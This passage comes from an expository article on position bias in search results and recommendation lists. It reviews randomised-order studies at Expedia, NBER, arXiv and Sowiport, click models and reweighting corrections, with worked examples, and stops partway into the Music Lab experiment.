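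Effort could also explain why participants at Cornell paid less attention to results they had to scroll to see. It is a weaker explanation for the findings of the Covid-19 experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, because everyone in those had to scroll to the bottom. However, people may have scrolled past the lower results without reading them.

A second explanation is that people trust the engine to put the best result first. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that moving the right result down the list hurt performance much more when people were looking for a fact than when they wanted a particular website. People looking for facts tried the top results even when these seemed less relevant, which Guan and Cutrell attribute to confidence in the ranking. But participants in the Covid-19 experiments did not rate higher-ranked results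 as more trustworthy. People might still take a high rank as a sign that a page answers their question, but not that it is accurate.

Such reliance on rank can be rational. In Ma's *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026), a user knows that the engine orders results by an imperfect measure of relevance. Each inspection costs her a fixed amount of effort and shows her how relevant that result is. Before she inspects a result, she expects:

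relevance of the result = quality of the page as a whole + bonus for the result's rank

The bonus is positive near the top of the list and negative near the bottom, and it is larger when the engine is more reliable. Since every inspection takes the same effort, the user does best to start at the top and work down. After each inspection, she updates her estimate of the whole page's quality. She stops when the best result she has found exceeds that estimate by a required margin, which shrinks as she moves down the list.

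In this model, a user may stop after the first result because it is so good that looking further is not worth the effort, because it is so bad that she gives up on the page, or because the engine is so reliable that she would have stopped there whatever she found. The model therefore predicts that people are most likely to continue after a mediocre result. In many standard models of clicking, by contrast, a worse result never makes people less likely to continue.

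Ma also tested the approach on records from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Rankings learned from how far down users looked matched experts' judgements better than comparable rankings learned from clicks. So how far down users look helps to estimate relevance, but this could be true even if people do not reason as the model assumes.

Ma's model does not include users comparing summaries before they click, but the same logic applies to that step. Suppose an engine puts the better of two results first 80% of the time, a user who compares their summaries picks the better one 70% of the time, and the engine's errors are independent of the user's. If the second summary looks better to her, either the engine is right and she is wrong (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) or the reverse (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). The probability that the first result is the better one is then 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%, so she should click it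 even though its summary looks worse to her.

This policy works on average but fails when the worse result is on top by accident. Users cannot tell when this has happened because they rely on the engine's general record. A good engine's mistakes may therefore be especially hard to correct through clicks. Ma proves that, if inspecting results is worthwhile at all, users inspect only the first one once the ranking is reliable enough, even if it is still imperfect. The engine then gets no evidence that a lower result is better.

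The experiments do not settle which explanation is right, and more than one may be. People who trust the engine and people who make this calculation would click much the same results. The grid study fits both explanations, since position conveys little when the order is unclear, but the grid also changed how people moved their eyes across the page. Researchers could run a cleaner test by keeping the list and telling some participants that its order was random. Those participants would still have reason to click the top results to save effort, but not because of trust or inference.

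### Newer results pages

Google's pages now contain much more than ten links. Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025), in *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, recorded 47 people using 2,776 real Google pages for shopping queries. Participants imagined they wanted to buy a product and clicked the item they would choose. Edmonds (2026), in *AllSERP*, later identified the other elements on these pages so researchers could compare what people looked at with what they clicked.

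The first ordinary result got a click on 37% of pages. When Edmonds also counted advertisements and other blocks as positions, the top position got a click only 19% of the time and the second 23%. People often looked at these blocks without clicking them. They looked at nearly every row of product advertisements at the top of a page, but these rows got only about 10% of clicks. They looked at 44% of the "People also ask" boxes, which list related questions, but clicked only two in the whole dataset.

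Position seemed to matter less within the rows of advertisements. In rows with four products, the shares of clicks from left to right were 29%, 22%, 22% and 27%, though based on only 159 clicks. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) likewise reports that established assumptions about web search do not hold in carousels, the rows of items that users scroll sideways.

The shopping data come from desktop screens in late 2022 and early 2023, before Google placed AI summaries above its results. A phone shows fewer results at once, so if attention drops where scrolling begins, as it did at Cornell, the drop should come higher up the list. The 37% for the first ordinary result partly reflects relevance, so it does not measure position bias alone.

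## Randomised orderings on live services and the size of the effect

Click-through rates usually fall steeply from the top of a list to the bottom. As in the example of the parenting site and the health agency, this drop overstates position bias because better results tend to be placed higher. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes the same problem at Thumbtack, an online marketplace.

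*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a typical raw curve from a platform for short-term jobs. The chance that a user marked a recommendation as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between first and sixteenth place. The paper presents this only as descriptive evidence, because the platform had not randomised the order within each list.

Raw data can greatly overstate the effect of position. *CITECHOICE* (2026) measured how often AI search agents, rather than people, cited documents at each place in the search results. In the raw data, the citation rate fell by 42.3 percentage points from first to fifth place. When the researchers replayed searches with the order changed, moving a document above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 points. A separate check on 56 pairs put the effect at zero, give or take about five points. These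 comparisons involve different documents, so they do not show exactly how much of the raw decline came from position.

### Shuffles and swaps

A service can isolate the effect of position on clicks by randomly shuffling the top results for a small share of its traffic. Over many searches, the results in each position are then equally relevant on average, so any difference in clicks between positions comes from position itself. Dividing the clicks in first place by the clicks in second place gives the position ratio.

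A gentler method is to swap two neighbouring results half the time and leave the rest of the page alone. Each experiment gives the ratio of clicks between two neighbouring positions, and multiplying these ratios gives the ratio for positions further apart. If first place gets 1.5 times the clicks of second, and second gets 1.2 times the clicks of third, then first place gets 1.8 times the clicks of third.

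Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, tried both methods on two Google services that search a person's own emails and stored files. They shuffled the top three emails or the top five files, and in separate experiments swapped neighbouring results. The two methods gave closely matching curves, which supports the usual assumption that examination depends on position alone. Raw click rates fell more steeply than the swaps implied. The paper plots the curves but does not give figures for each position.

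The researchers did report how much the experiments worsened search for users. They divided one by the position of the clicked result and averaged this over searches, so the measure falls when people have to go further down the list. Fully shuffling the results lowered it by 14% for emails and 31% for files. Swapping only the top two results lowered it by 7% for emails and 12% for files, and swaps further down had no clear effect. These losses also show that relevance affected clicks. If people had clicked by position alone, they would have clicked the same positions as before and the measure would not have changed.

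A click on an email cannot keep that email at the top of other people's results, because nobody else has it. *Learning with Sparse and Biased Feedback for Personal Search* (Bendersky, Wang and colleagues, 2018) explains that the search engine learns instead from features that many emails share, such as a subject line typical of order receipts. Position bias then distorts what the engine learns about kinds of email. Earlier work at Google, *Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search* (2016), identified one such distortion. Searches whose right answer sits low in the list produce fewer clicks, so these searches are underrepresented in the training data.

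In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell et al. (2008) altered the ranking of a major web search engine and tested four explanations for the change in clicks. Two simple explanations, that some users click the first result indiscriminately and that attention just fades with rank, fitted badly. A cascade model, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they find a worthwhile result, fitted best for the top positions.

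In a cascade, the position ratio depends on how good the top result is. If it satisfies 60% of users, only 40% reach the second result, and the ratio between the two positions is 2.5. If it satisfies 20%, the ratio is 1.25. A bad top result therefore loses much of the advantage of its position, because dissatisfied users keep reading. When the second result would satisfy half of the users who reach it, the top result keeps its lead only if it satisfies more than a third of all users.

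### Clicks in randomly ordered lists

For five months from March 2017, one recommendation service supplied lists of six related papers to Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a reference manager. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* covers about 10 million of these recommendations, roughly half of them in shuffled lists, and 12,543 clicks. In the shuffled lists on Sowiport, first place had a click-through rate of 0.189%, compared with an average of 0.123% over all six positions. On JabRef the rates were 1.276% and 0.683%. First place therefore got about 1.7 times as many clicks as the average for the other five positions on Sowiport, and 2.3 times as many on JabRef.

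Sowiport's users did notice quality. Papers drawn at random from the whole collection had a click-through rate of 0.012%, about a tenth of the usual rate. The paper that the algorithm scored as most relevant got 29% more clicks than the average paper in the same position, wherever the shuffle had put it. That is much less than the advantage of first place, so an average recommendation at the top would usually get more clicks than the highest-scoring paper lower down. Because the algorithm measures relevance imperfectly, a paper that suited a particular reader well might have a larger advantage.

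Position bias also appears when people choose hotels, a more expensive decision than opening a paper. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 searches made on Expedia between November 2012 and June 2013. Expedia had listed the hotels in random order in almost a third of these searches. In the random lists, hotels in the first five places were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than hotels below twentieth place. For hotels in sixth to tenth place, the difference was 2.7 points. The average hotel got a click about 4.4% of the time, so these differences imply a click rate of roughly 9% in the first five places and just under 3% below the twentieth, a ratio of a little over three.

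Expedia released only searches in which the user clicked at least one hotel. This inflates the click rates by the same factor in every position, so it does not change the ratio between positions. That ratio may not apply to users who clicked nothing.

Two recent experiments used imitation feeds instead of live services. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's trending feed and asked them to pick one to three posts to read. They rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions, so each post kept nearly the same neighbours. A post in sixth to tenth place had about 40% lower odds of being picked than the same post at the top.

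D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, asked people in the United States to choose one of ten news articles about the same event, on each of four political topics. Among the 204 participants who were shown the articles' likes and shares, the top article got 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%, a ratio of 2.3. The effect of position varied by topic and was not statistically significant for climate change.

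D'Ignazi and colleagues also assigned the like counts at random, independently of position, which separates the effect of copying from position bias. The article with the most likes got 21% of clicks and the one with the fewest got 7.2%, a ratio of 2.9. In their model the advantages of likes and position multiply, so on a feed that displays likes and also ranks by them, the top article could be more than six times as likely to get a click as an equally appealing one at the bottom. This combined advantage would keep a much worse article at the top than position alone could.

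Chan and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of visible upvotes or comment counts. The range of the counts may explain why the results differ. Posts on a trending feed are all popular, so their counts do little to distinguish them, whereas D'Ignazi and colleagues used counts from a few likes to about a thousand and deliberately exaggerated the differences.

### Looking and choosing

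A higher position might only bring an item more clicks, or it might also make people think better of the item once they have opened it. The Expedia data make it possible to separate these effects because they include bookings. After someone clicked a hotel in a randomly ordered list, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. About 7% of clicks in these lists ended in a booking, and Ursu's estimates are consistent with a drop in that rate of at most about half a percentage point between first and twentieth place.

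Hotels higher in the list still got more bookings in total because more people clicked them. A site that ranked hotels by total bookings could therefore keep a worse hotel at the top, just as it could if it ranked them by clicks. Bookings per click would be a much fairer measure, although hotels far down the list might get too few clicks for a reliable estimate. In Expedia's normal order, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click. The result for random lists rules out position as the reason, but the hotels near the top may have been better.

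Ursu also tested why people click less further down. At certain positions in the list, including the fifth, Expedia often inserted an advertisement for an unnamed hotel at a discount. This moved the next hotel down one place on the screen without changing its rank. People were less likely to click a hotel when an advertisement had moved it down. Ursu concludes that position changes the effort of searching, not what people expect of a hotel. However, the advertisement may also have drawn attention away from the hotel below it, which would produce the same result.

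Using a model of how people search, Ursu estimates the effect of one position at $2.64 on average, when the average hotel cost $160 a night. Earlier estimates were as high as $35. They came from data without random ordering, corrected statistically for the better hotels being at the top.

The Reddit experiment also suggests that rank affects attention more than judgement. Participants' ratings of the posts' relevance, trustworthiness and quality did not differ significantly with rank, which is consistent with the Covid-19 experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Participants also rarely named position as a reason for their choices.

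### A short time at the top with lasting effects

Researchers can use weekly and daily announcements of new research papers to test whether a paper's position in a list has long-term effects. The order lasts for one announcement, but they can count the paper's citations for years afterwards.

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, sends more than 23,000 subscribers a weekly email listing about 20 new papers. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues studied the emails from 2012 to 2014 in *It's Good to Be First* (2017). The order of the papers then depended on when staff finished administrative checks, which authors could not predict. Being listed first was unrelated to signs of quality, such as having a highly cited author.

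Feenberg and colleagues report that the paper listed first got about 33% more views, 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. These figures are differences in logarithms, equivalent to ordinary increases of about 39%, 34% and 31%. The citation estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 69%. The effect on readers who saw a paper in first place may be larger than these estimates, because about half of the subscribers received a list of selected topics in which a different paper could come first.

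Authors could influence their place in the daily announcements of arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers. The announcements list papers roughly in order of arrival after a 4 p.m. deadline, so some authors submitted just after the deadline to appear at the top. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004. They assumed that authors whose papers arrived in the first ten minutes were trying to get a high place, and that those whose papers arrived more than half an hour after the deadline were not. The early papers had a median of 20 citations and the later ones 9, so authors seem to have promoted their better work.

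Papers in first place had a median citation count 83% higher than papers lower down. For papers that reached first place by accident, the advantage was 44%, so the raw comparison nearly doubled the apparent benefit. Only 147 astrophysics papers came first by accident, but pooling the top three places gives a more reliable comparison, with a median of 12 citations against 9 for papers in tenth to fortieth place. In two areas of high-energy physics, accidental first place raised the median by 38% and 71%.

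These groups may have differed by more than chance. A late paper could come first if few authors had submitted early, so it may have faced weaker competition that day.

The advantage in citations was mostly no larger than the advantage in readers. In astrophysics, accidental first place on arXiv raised early downloads by 53% and citations by 44%, and in one of the two physics areas it raised them by 44% and 38%. In the other physics area, citations rose more than downloads, by 71% compared with 46%. The NBER estimates are also slightly lower for citations than for views. Citations could in principle magnify an early lead, since researchers find papers through other papers' references and through search engines that favour cited work. If this feedback were strong, the advantage in citations should grow well beyond the advantage in readers. These results are only weak evidence against strong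 feedback, because many citations come from specialists who would have found the paper anyway, which would hide some amplification among everyone else.

In September 2015 the NBER started randomising the order in each announcement.

### How large the ratios are

The table brings together the estimates from randomised and nearly random orders. A dash means that the study does not give that comparison.

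| Service and date of the data | Outcome | First against second | First against fifth | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sowiport recommendations, 2017 | Clicks | – | – | 1.7, first against the average of the other five |
| JabRef recommendations, 2017 | Clicks | – | – | 2.3, first against the average of the other five |
| Expedia hotels, 2012–13 | Clicks | – | – | About 3, first five places against those below twentieth |
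| NBER emails, 2013–14 | Views | 1.34 | 1.47 | – |
| NBER emails, 2013–14 | Downloads | 1.26 | 1.43 | – |
| NBER emails, 2012–13 | Citations | 1.20 | 1.31 | – |
| arXiv astrophysics, 2002–04 | Downloads | – | – | 1.53, accidental first place against lower places |
| arXiv astrophysics, 2002–04 | Citations | – | – | 1.44, accidental first place against lower places |
| Imitation Reddit feed, 2025 | Selections | – | – | About 1.7 in odds, first against sixth to tenth |
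| Imitation news list, 2026 | Clicks | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3, first against tenth |

The NBER ratios come from a regression that includes a steady decline with position and additional effects for first, second and last place. The news list ratios for second and fifth place rest on the assumption, used in the model of D'Ignazi and colleagues, that each step down reduces clicks by the same proportion.

Under the lock-in rule, a ratio of 1.34 would keep the first item ahead of the second if it were at least 75% as good. With a ratio of 1.47, the first item would stay ahead of the fifth if it were at least 68% as good. JabRef's ratio of 2.3 would keep a first item ahead of a lower one even if it were only 44% as good, and Expedia's ratio would keep a hotel ahead of one below twentieth place even if it were only about a third as appealing. The advantage over a near neighbour is therefore modest in the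 NBER emails and the news list, but a good item that starts far down a long list can face a much larger disadvantage. These figures assume that each service ranks by clicks, which the NBER and arXiv announcements did not do.

These ratios are all far below the very uncertain estimate of 5 from the small Cornell experiment with swapped Google results. None of the services in the table is a general web search engine, and people may rely more on rank when they search the web for a single fact.

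### Why the ratios differ

The same service produced the recommendations on Sowiport and JabRef, yet JabRef's ratio was clearly higher. Sowiport is a website and JabRef is a desktop program, so the difference may come from the interface, the users or what they were doing when the list appeared.

The effect of position probably depends on how much of the list fits on the screen. The arXiv announcements included full abstracts, so readers could see only about two papers before they had to scroll. The NBER email listed the titles compactly before the abstracts. Even so, the estimated gain in views from first place was larger in emails with more than 20 papers (48%) than in shorter ones (34%). People have to scroll sooner on phones, and Ursu expected rankings to matter more there because mobile users also search less patiently.

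Some people read lists from the bottom. In the NBER emails, the last paper got about 18% more views than its position would otherwise predict. Haque and Ginsparg's follow-up paper, *Last but not Least* (2010), found that arXiv papers near the end of the daily announcement also gained readers and citations. The website offered a page with the order reversed, which put the last paper at the top, and roughly 85% of computer scientists and 75% of mathematicians who read the listings on the web used it.

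The task determines when people stop. A subscriber to the NBER email can open several papers, whereas each Expedia search led to only 1.12 clicks on average. If most people stop after one satisfactory item, items further down lose more clicks. Time pressure may have a similar effect. The paper listed first in the NBER email had an advantage in views of about 29% in July and August and 45% during the rest of the year. Feenberg and colleagues suggest this may be because academics are less busy in summer. Expertise seems to reduce the advantage only a little, as it was 32% among subscribers with university email addresses and 40% among all readers.

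A familiar name can also lead people to click below the top result. Ursu cites work by Baye and colleagues (2014) on Google and Bing, which found that ignoring the link between quality and rank overstates the effect of position and understates that of a well-known name. People searching their own files may similarly recognise the right one wherever it appears. D'Ignazi and colleagues hid the names of the news outlets, so their participants could not look for a source they already trusted. On a real news site, familiar outlets might lose less than unknown ones by appearing lower down.

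## Estimating position bias from ordinary click records

Shuffling results makes a service worse for the people who see the shuffled lists, so most services estimate position bias from ordinary click records. A typical record lists the query, the items on the page, their positions and the items the user clicked, but not what the user looked at. Engineers therefore need a model of how people read the page, and the accuracy of their estimate depends on the accuracy of that model.

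### Models of a click

The position-based model multiplies examination probability by relevance, as in the example of the parenting site and the health agency. It assumes that the other items on the page do not affect whether someone looks at a position, and that once they have looked, the position does not affect whether they click.

In the cascade model, users click the first relevant item and leave, so for the item in third place:

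chance of a click = (1 − relevance of first item) × (1 − relevance of second item) × relevance of third item

If the three items have relevances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the third gets a click from 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 14%, of users. Under this model, someone who clicked the third item must have seen and rejected the first two, and never saw the fourth. An engineer can therefore estimate an item's relevance by dividing its clicks by the number of users who saw it. But the model allows only one click per search. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, found two or more clicks in 13% of the Baidu searches they analysed.

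Neither model includes trust bias. To add it, researchers let users sometimes click an irrelevant item that they have examined:

chance of a click = examination probability × [relevance × chance of clicking a relevant item + (1 − relevance) × chance of clicking an irrelevant item]

Both chances inside the brackets can vary with position. If users examine the first result 80% of the time and, when they do, click an irrelevant page there 25% of the time, that page gets 200 clicks per 1,000 showings. To recover relevance, an engineer has to subtract these clicks before doing any division.

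### The same page at two ranks

Search companies regularly replace their rankers and often run two at once to compare them. For the same query, one ranker may put a page first and another may put it third. If the page is equally relevant both times, dividing its click rate in first place by its click rate in third place gives the position ratio. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) calls this intervention harvesting, because past ranker changes serve as unplanned experiments.

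The method has to account for how often each page appeared in each position. In this invented example, users examine the first position 80% of the time and the third position 20% of the time, so the true ratio of the two examination rates is 4.

| Page | Showings in first place | Clicks in first place | Showings in third place | Clicks in third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, relevance 0.6 | 900 | 432 | 100 | 12 |
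| Y, relevance 0.2 | 100 | 16 | 900 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 448 | 1,000 | 48 |

The totals give a ratio of 9.3 because the better page was usually first, but the ratio for each page separately is 4. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) solves this problem by dividing each click by the number of times the page appeared in that position for that query. Pages X and Y then each count equally towards both positions.

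Harvesting fails if pages change position because users' interest in them has changed. A ranker might move an old article about measles to the top during an outbreak, when more people want to read it, and the extra clicks would look like an effect of being ranked first. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues suspect that many position changes in Baidu's records have such causes. The strength of the bias can also differ between kinds of search, and *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the method to allow for this.

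Rare queries may never produce the same page at two ranks, so Regression-EM, which Wang and colleagues developed for Google's email and file search, compares similar items instead of identical ones. It starts with guesses for the probability that a user examines a result and the probability that the result is relevant, and uses them to estimate whether a user who did not click had looked. If the guesses are 0.5 and 0.4, 80% of showings should produce no click. In 30% of all showings, the user looked but did not want the item, so the chance that a user who did not click had looked is 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 37.5%. The method averages these estimates over the whole record to improve its guesses, and repeats the process until they barely change.

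On the Baidu records, regression-EM and three versions of intervention harvesting produced broadly similar estimates, all with a strong bias towards the top.

### Reweighting the clicks

Once engineers have estimated the examination probabilities, they can apply inverse propensity weighting, as in the vaccine example. Say that users examine source A, in first place, 80% of the time, and that it gets 240 clicks in 1,000 showings. They examine source B, in third place, 20% of the time, and it gets 90 clicks. The raw click-through rates are 24% and 9%, and the corrected rates are:

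- A: 0.24 ÷ 0.8 = 0.30
- B: 0.09 ÷ 0.2 = 0.45

The order reverses. Survey researchers used the same idea earlier. If a survey reaches only one in five young people, each one who answers can be counted as five.

When a source has appeared in several positions, the engineer divides the clicks from each position by that position's examination probability, adds the results and divides by the total number of showings. If B later gets 180 clicks from 500 showings in first place, its corrected rate is still (90 ÷ 0.2 + 180 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 1,500 = 0.45.

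Only the ratio between the examination probabilities affects the order. If the true figures were 40% and 10%, the corrected rates would be 0.60 and 0.90, and B would still lead by the same factor. Intervention harvesting measures only ratios, so its estimates are enough for this correction.

If the estimated position ratio is wrong, corrected clicks still favour one position over another. In a ranking by corrected clicks, the position ratio in the lock-in rule becomes the true ratio divided by the estimated one. Here the true ratio is 4, and B is 1.5 times as good as A. If an engineer estimates the ratio at 2.5, A keeps an advantage of 1.6, which is more than 1.5, so A stays on top. If the estimate is 6, the ratio in the rule falls to 0.67, which favours the lower source. The top source would then have to be more than 1.5 times as good as the one in third place to stay ahead.

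Trust bias can make the correction fail even when the examination probabilities are right. The page that nobody wants gets 200 clicks in first place, which gives it a corrected relevance of 0.25. If users click nothing irrelevant in third place, a page there that a fifth of them want gets 40 clicks and a corrected relevance of 0.20, so it stays below the page that nobody wants.

The correction also magnifies random variation in clicks. With 1,000 showings, a 95% confidence interval for A's corrected relevance runs from about 0.27 to 0.33, while B's runs from 0.36 to 0.54. If B were ranked so low that only 2% of users looked at it, it would get about nine clicks and its interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.74. Engineers often limit the weights to reduce this variation. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues treated any examination probability below 0.1 as 0.1. With 2% of users examining B, that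 rule would lower its corrected relevance from 0.45 to 0.09. The limit makes estimates steadier, but it restores much of the bias against the sources that users examine least.

When clicks are scarce, a ranker trained on clicks corrected for position bias can be worse than the one it replaces. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, trains the new ranker to maximise a cautious lower estimate of its performance, so that it should do at least as well as the current one. This guarantee depends on the click model being right, so Gupta also develops a method that does not need a click model. Such caution probably also helps keep a locked-in source at the top, because there is usually little evidence that a source low in the list is better.

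Most methods give a single number for each source, without indicating how reliable that number is. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) instead train a neural network to give a range of plausible values for each item's relevance. They also estimate a similar range for the probability that users examine each position. In their experiments, the ranges captured uncertainty about items absent from the model's training data. They present the widths of the ranges as a useful approximation, since the training method could in theory shrink every range to a single point.

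### When relevance and position cannot be separated

In the example of A and B, the examination probabilities were given. If A has always ranked first and B has always ranked third, very different explanations can fit the same clicks.

| Examination of first place | Examination of third place | Relevance of A | Relevance of B | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.45 | B |
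| 80% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Neither |
| 80% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.15 | A |

Each row predicts 240 clicks for A and 90 for B per 1,000 showings. A million more showings in the same order would make the click rates more precise, but would not reveal which row is true. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

The problem disappears if enough items change places. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) represents each position as a point and joins two points if the same item has appeared in both positions for the same query. If every point can be reached from every other, relevance can be recovered from the record up to a common scale. For example, if one page has appeared in first and second place and another in second and third, first place can be compared with third. But if items move only within the top three or only within the places below, no item links the two groups, and the record cannot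 show how many clicks a good source in fourth place loses because of its position. The paper finds that this can happen even in large real datasets.

Lock-in therefore makes itself harder to correct, because once an order settles, everyone sees the same sources in the same places, and new clicks no longer help to separate relevance from position. Engineers may still be able to use records from before the order settled, or from other queries if position bias is similar there. They face a related problem when they use old clicks to predict how a new ranking would perform. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) shows that several standard estimators are unavoidably biased if the old ranker never varied its order. The paper's alternative compares how likely users are to click each item under the old and new rankings. It works well if engineers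 can estimate the ratios of these probabilities accurately, but that again requires a good model of clicks.

Researchers can sometimes estimate position bias by comparing similar pages at different ranks, without seeing the same page at more than one rank. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) study two-tower models, which are common in industry. One part of the model scores an item's relevance from features such as its text, and another scores its position. The model adds the two scores to predict clicks, and the service then ranks by the relevance score alone. The researchers prove that a fixed order can be enough to estimate position bias if pages with similar features appear at different ranks and relevance changes smoothly with those features. In simulations of a million searches, a feature-based model recovered the position bias even when no pages changed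 places, but a model with a separate relevance score for each page failed unless some did.

The feature-based model succeeded because it had all the information that determined relevance. When the researchers gave the ranker 136 features but the click model only 100, confounding made the estimates of position bias wrong, and the errors grew as the order became less random. If a ranker favours well-known publishers and the click model has no data on reputation, the model may attribute some of the publishers' clicks to their high positions. It would then overestimate position bias and penalise sources that deserved their rank.

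Adding features reduces this risk but makes it harder to find similar pages at different ranks. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke also tried giving more weight to pages in positions where they rarely appeared. This removed the extra error caused by the ranker's preferences, but not the error from the missing features, and it had no effect when the order never varied. All their evidence comes from simulated clicks.

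A model can predict clicks well but still estimate poorly where people look. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and Moro, 2026) used eye-tracking recordings of 87 people choosing films from pages with ten rows of 15 films, similar to Netflix's. The researchers fitted a position-based model to the clicks from four different starting guesses. All four versions predicted new clicks equally well, with a score of −0.2304, where zero would be perfect. However, their combined scores for predicting both clicks and where people looked ranged from −0.74 to −0.90. Another model had the same click score but a worse combined score than a crude baseline in which people looked at only 2% of the films.

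An engineer with only the clicks could not have told these models apart, although the models would correct the clicks differently. In the main experiment, adding the eye-tracking data to the training gave the best scores on both measures. The dataset has only 2,387 clicks across 1,307 films, so a commercial service with far more clicks might get more consistent estimates.

The same recordings cast doubt on the position-based model. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* reports that, among films people had looked at, the chance of a click varied significantly between rows even though the rows were in random order, which the position-based model rules out. Trust could explain this variation, but so could differences in how long people looked at each row, since a single fixation of the eyes counted as looking.

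### Tests on real search clicks

Corrections usually work well when researchers simulate the clicks. They take real queries and pages that experts have graded for relevance, generate clicks with a known bias, and check how well a corrected ranker recovers the experts' order. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* uses this kind of test on a method that penalises any information about biases that leaks into the relevance scores. On data from Yahoo with both position and trust bias, the method scored 0.740 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.715 for an established correction. Such tests show that a method can remove the biases the researchers put in, but real users may behave differently.

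Baidu released a much harder test, with records of 1.2 billion searches from April 2022 and a separate set of queries whose results experts had graded from 0 to 4. In the original experiments, four standard corrections did no better overall than a ranker trained on raw clicks. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues suspected flaws in those experiments. For example, the weights came from a software library instead of Baidu's own clicks, and more than a fifth of the documents were placeholders. The team cleaned the data, estimated the bias properly and repeated the comparison.

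The corrections consistently improved predictions of clicks but barely improved agreement with the experts, and some made it worse. The table shows results for language models that the researchers trained from scratch. The score is higher when highly graded pages are placed near the top of the first ten, and a random order scores about 6.7.

| Training method | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity weighting | Another correction |
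|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 (two-tower model) |
| Comparing results within a list | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 (joint estimation of bias and relevance) |

Inverse propensity weighting lowered the score in both rows, and in the first row it did worse than a random order. Comparing pages within a list instead of scoring them separately helped more than any correction. Some corrections produced slight gains with smaller models. BM25, an old formula that scores how well the words of a page match the query, beat every ranker that learned from clicks.

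Later methods have done better on the same data by changing what the ranker learns from. *RewardRank* (2025) trains the ranker on whether a user clicked anything in the list. It scored 8.42, compared with 8.23 for the best uncorrected method tested alongside it and 7.88 for the better of two versions of inverse propensity weighting. Ma's method learns from how far down the page users looked. It scored 7.4% higher than the best click-trained ranker from Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, but still lower than BM25.

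Four estimates agreed that position bias was strong, so weak bias does not explain why the corrections gained so little. The test itself may be part of the explanation. Only 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data, and the experts graded pages from the top 1,000 candidates, while users had seen only the top ten. Experts and users may also prefer different pages. Someone searching for a quick answer, for example, may prefer a short page to the thorough one that an expert would grade highest.

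The lock-in rule concerns what users want, so a correction could weaken lock-in without bringing the ranking closer to experts' grades. In the vaccine example, that would help little if many parents wanted the frightening page. The better click predictions are more relevant to lock-in, but they are also limited evidence, because Hager, Deffayet and colleagues tested them only on pages in the positions where Baidu had placed them. They did not test predictions of how many clicks a page from the bottom would get if the engine moved it to the top.

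## Experiments in which earlier users' choices set the order for later ones

A company's click records contain a single history, so they cannot show whether the top source would reach the top again if the service started over with the same sources and similar users. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created a small online music market, Music Lab, and ran several copies of it side by side.

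The 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults in the United States, saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands. Clicking a title played the song, and the listener then rated it and could download it. A fifth of the participants, chosen at random, formed an independent group and saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, and nobody could see what happened in another world. A song's share of downloads in the independent group served as the measure of its quality.

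The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first version, songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a new random order for each participant, so downloads did not affect a song's position. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, so one person's download could change the order for the next. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give these figures for the eight worlds:

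| Measure | Random order, counts shown | Ranked by downloads, counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most downloaded song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Every ranked world was more unequal than any world with a random order. The Gini coefficient was only 0.19 in the independent group of the second version.

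In the ranked worlds, users were about ten times as likely to listen to the top song as to one in the middle of the list. Under the lock-in rule, the top song could stay ahead of the middle one even if listeners were only slightly more than a tenth as likely to download it as to download the middle one.

### What parallel worlds can show

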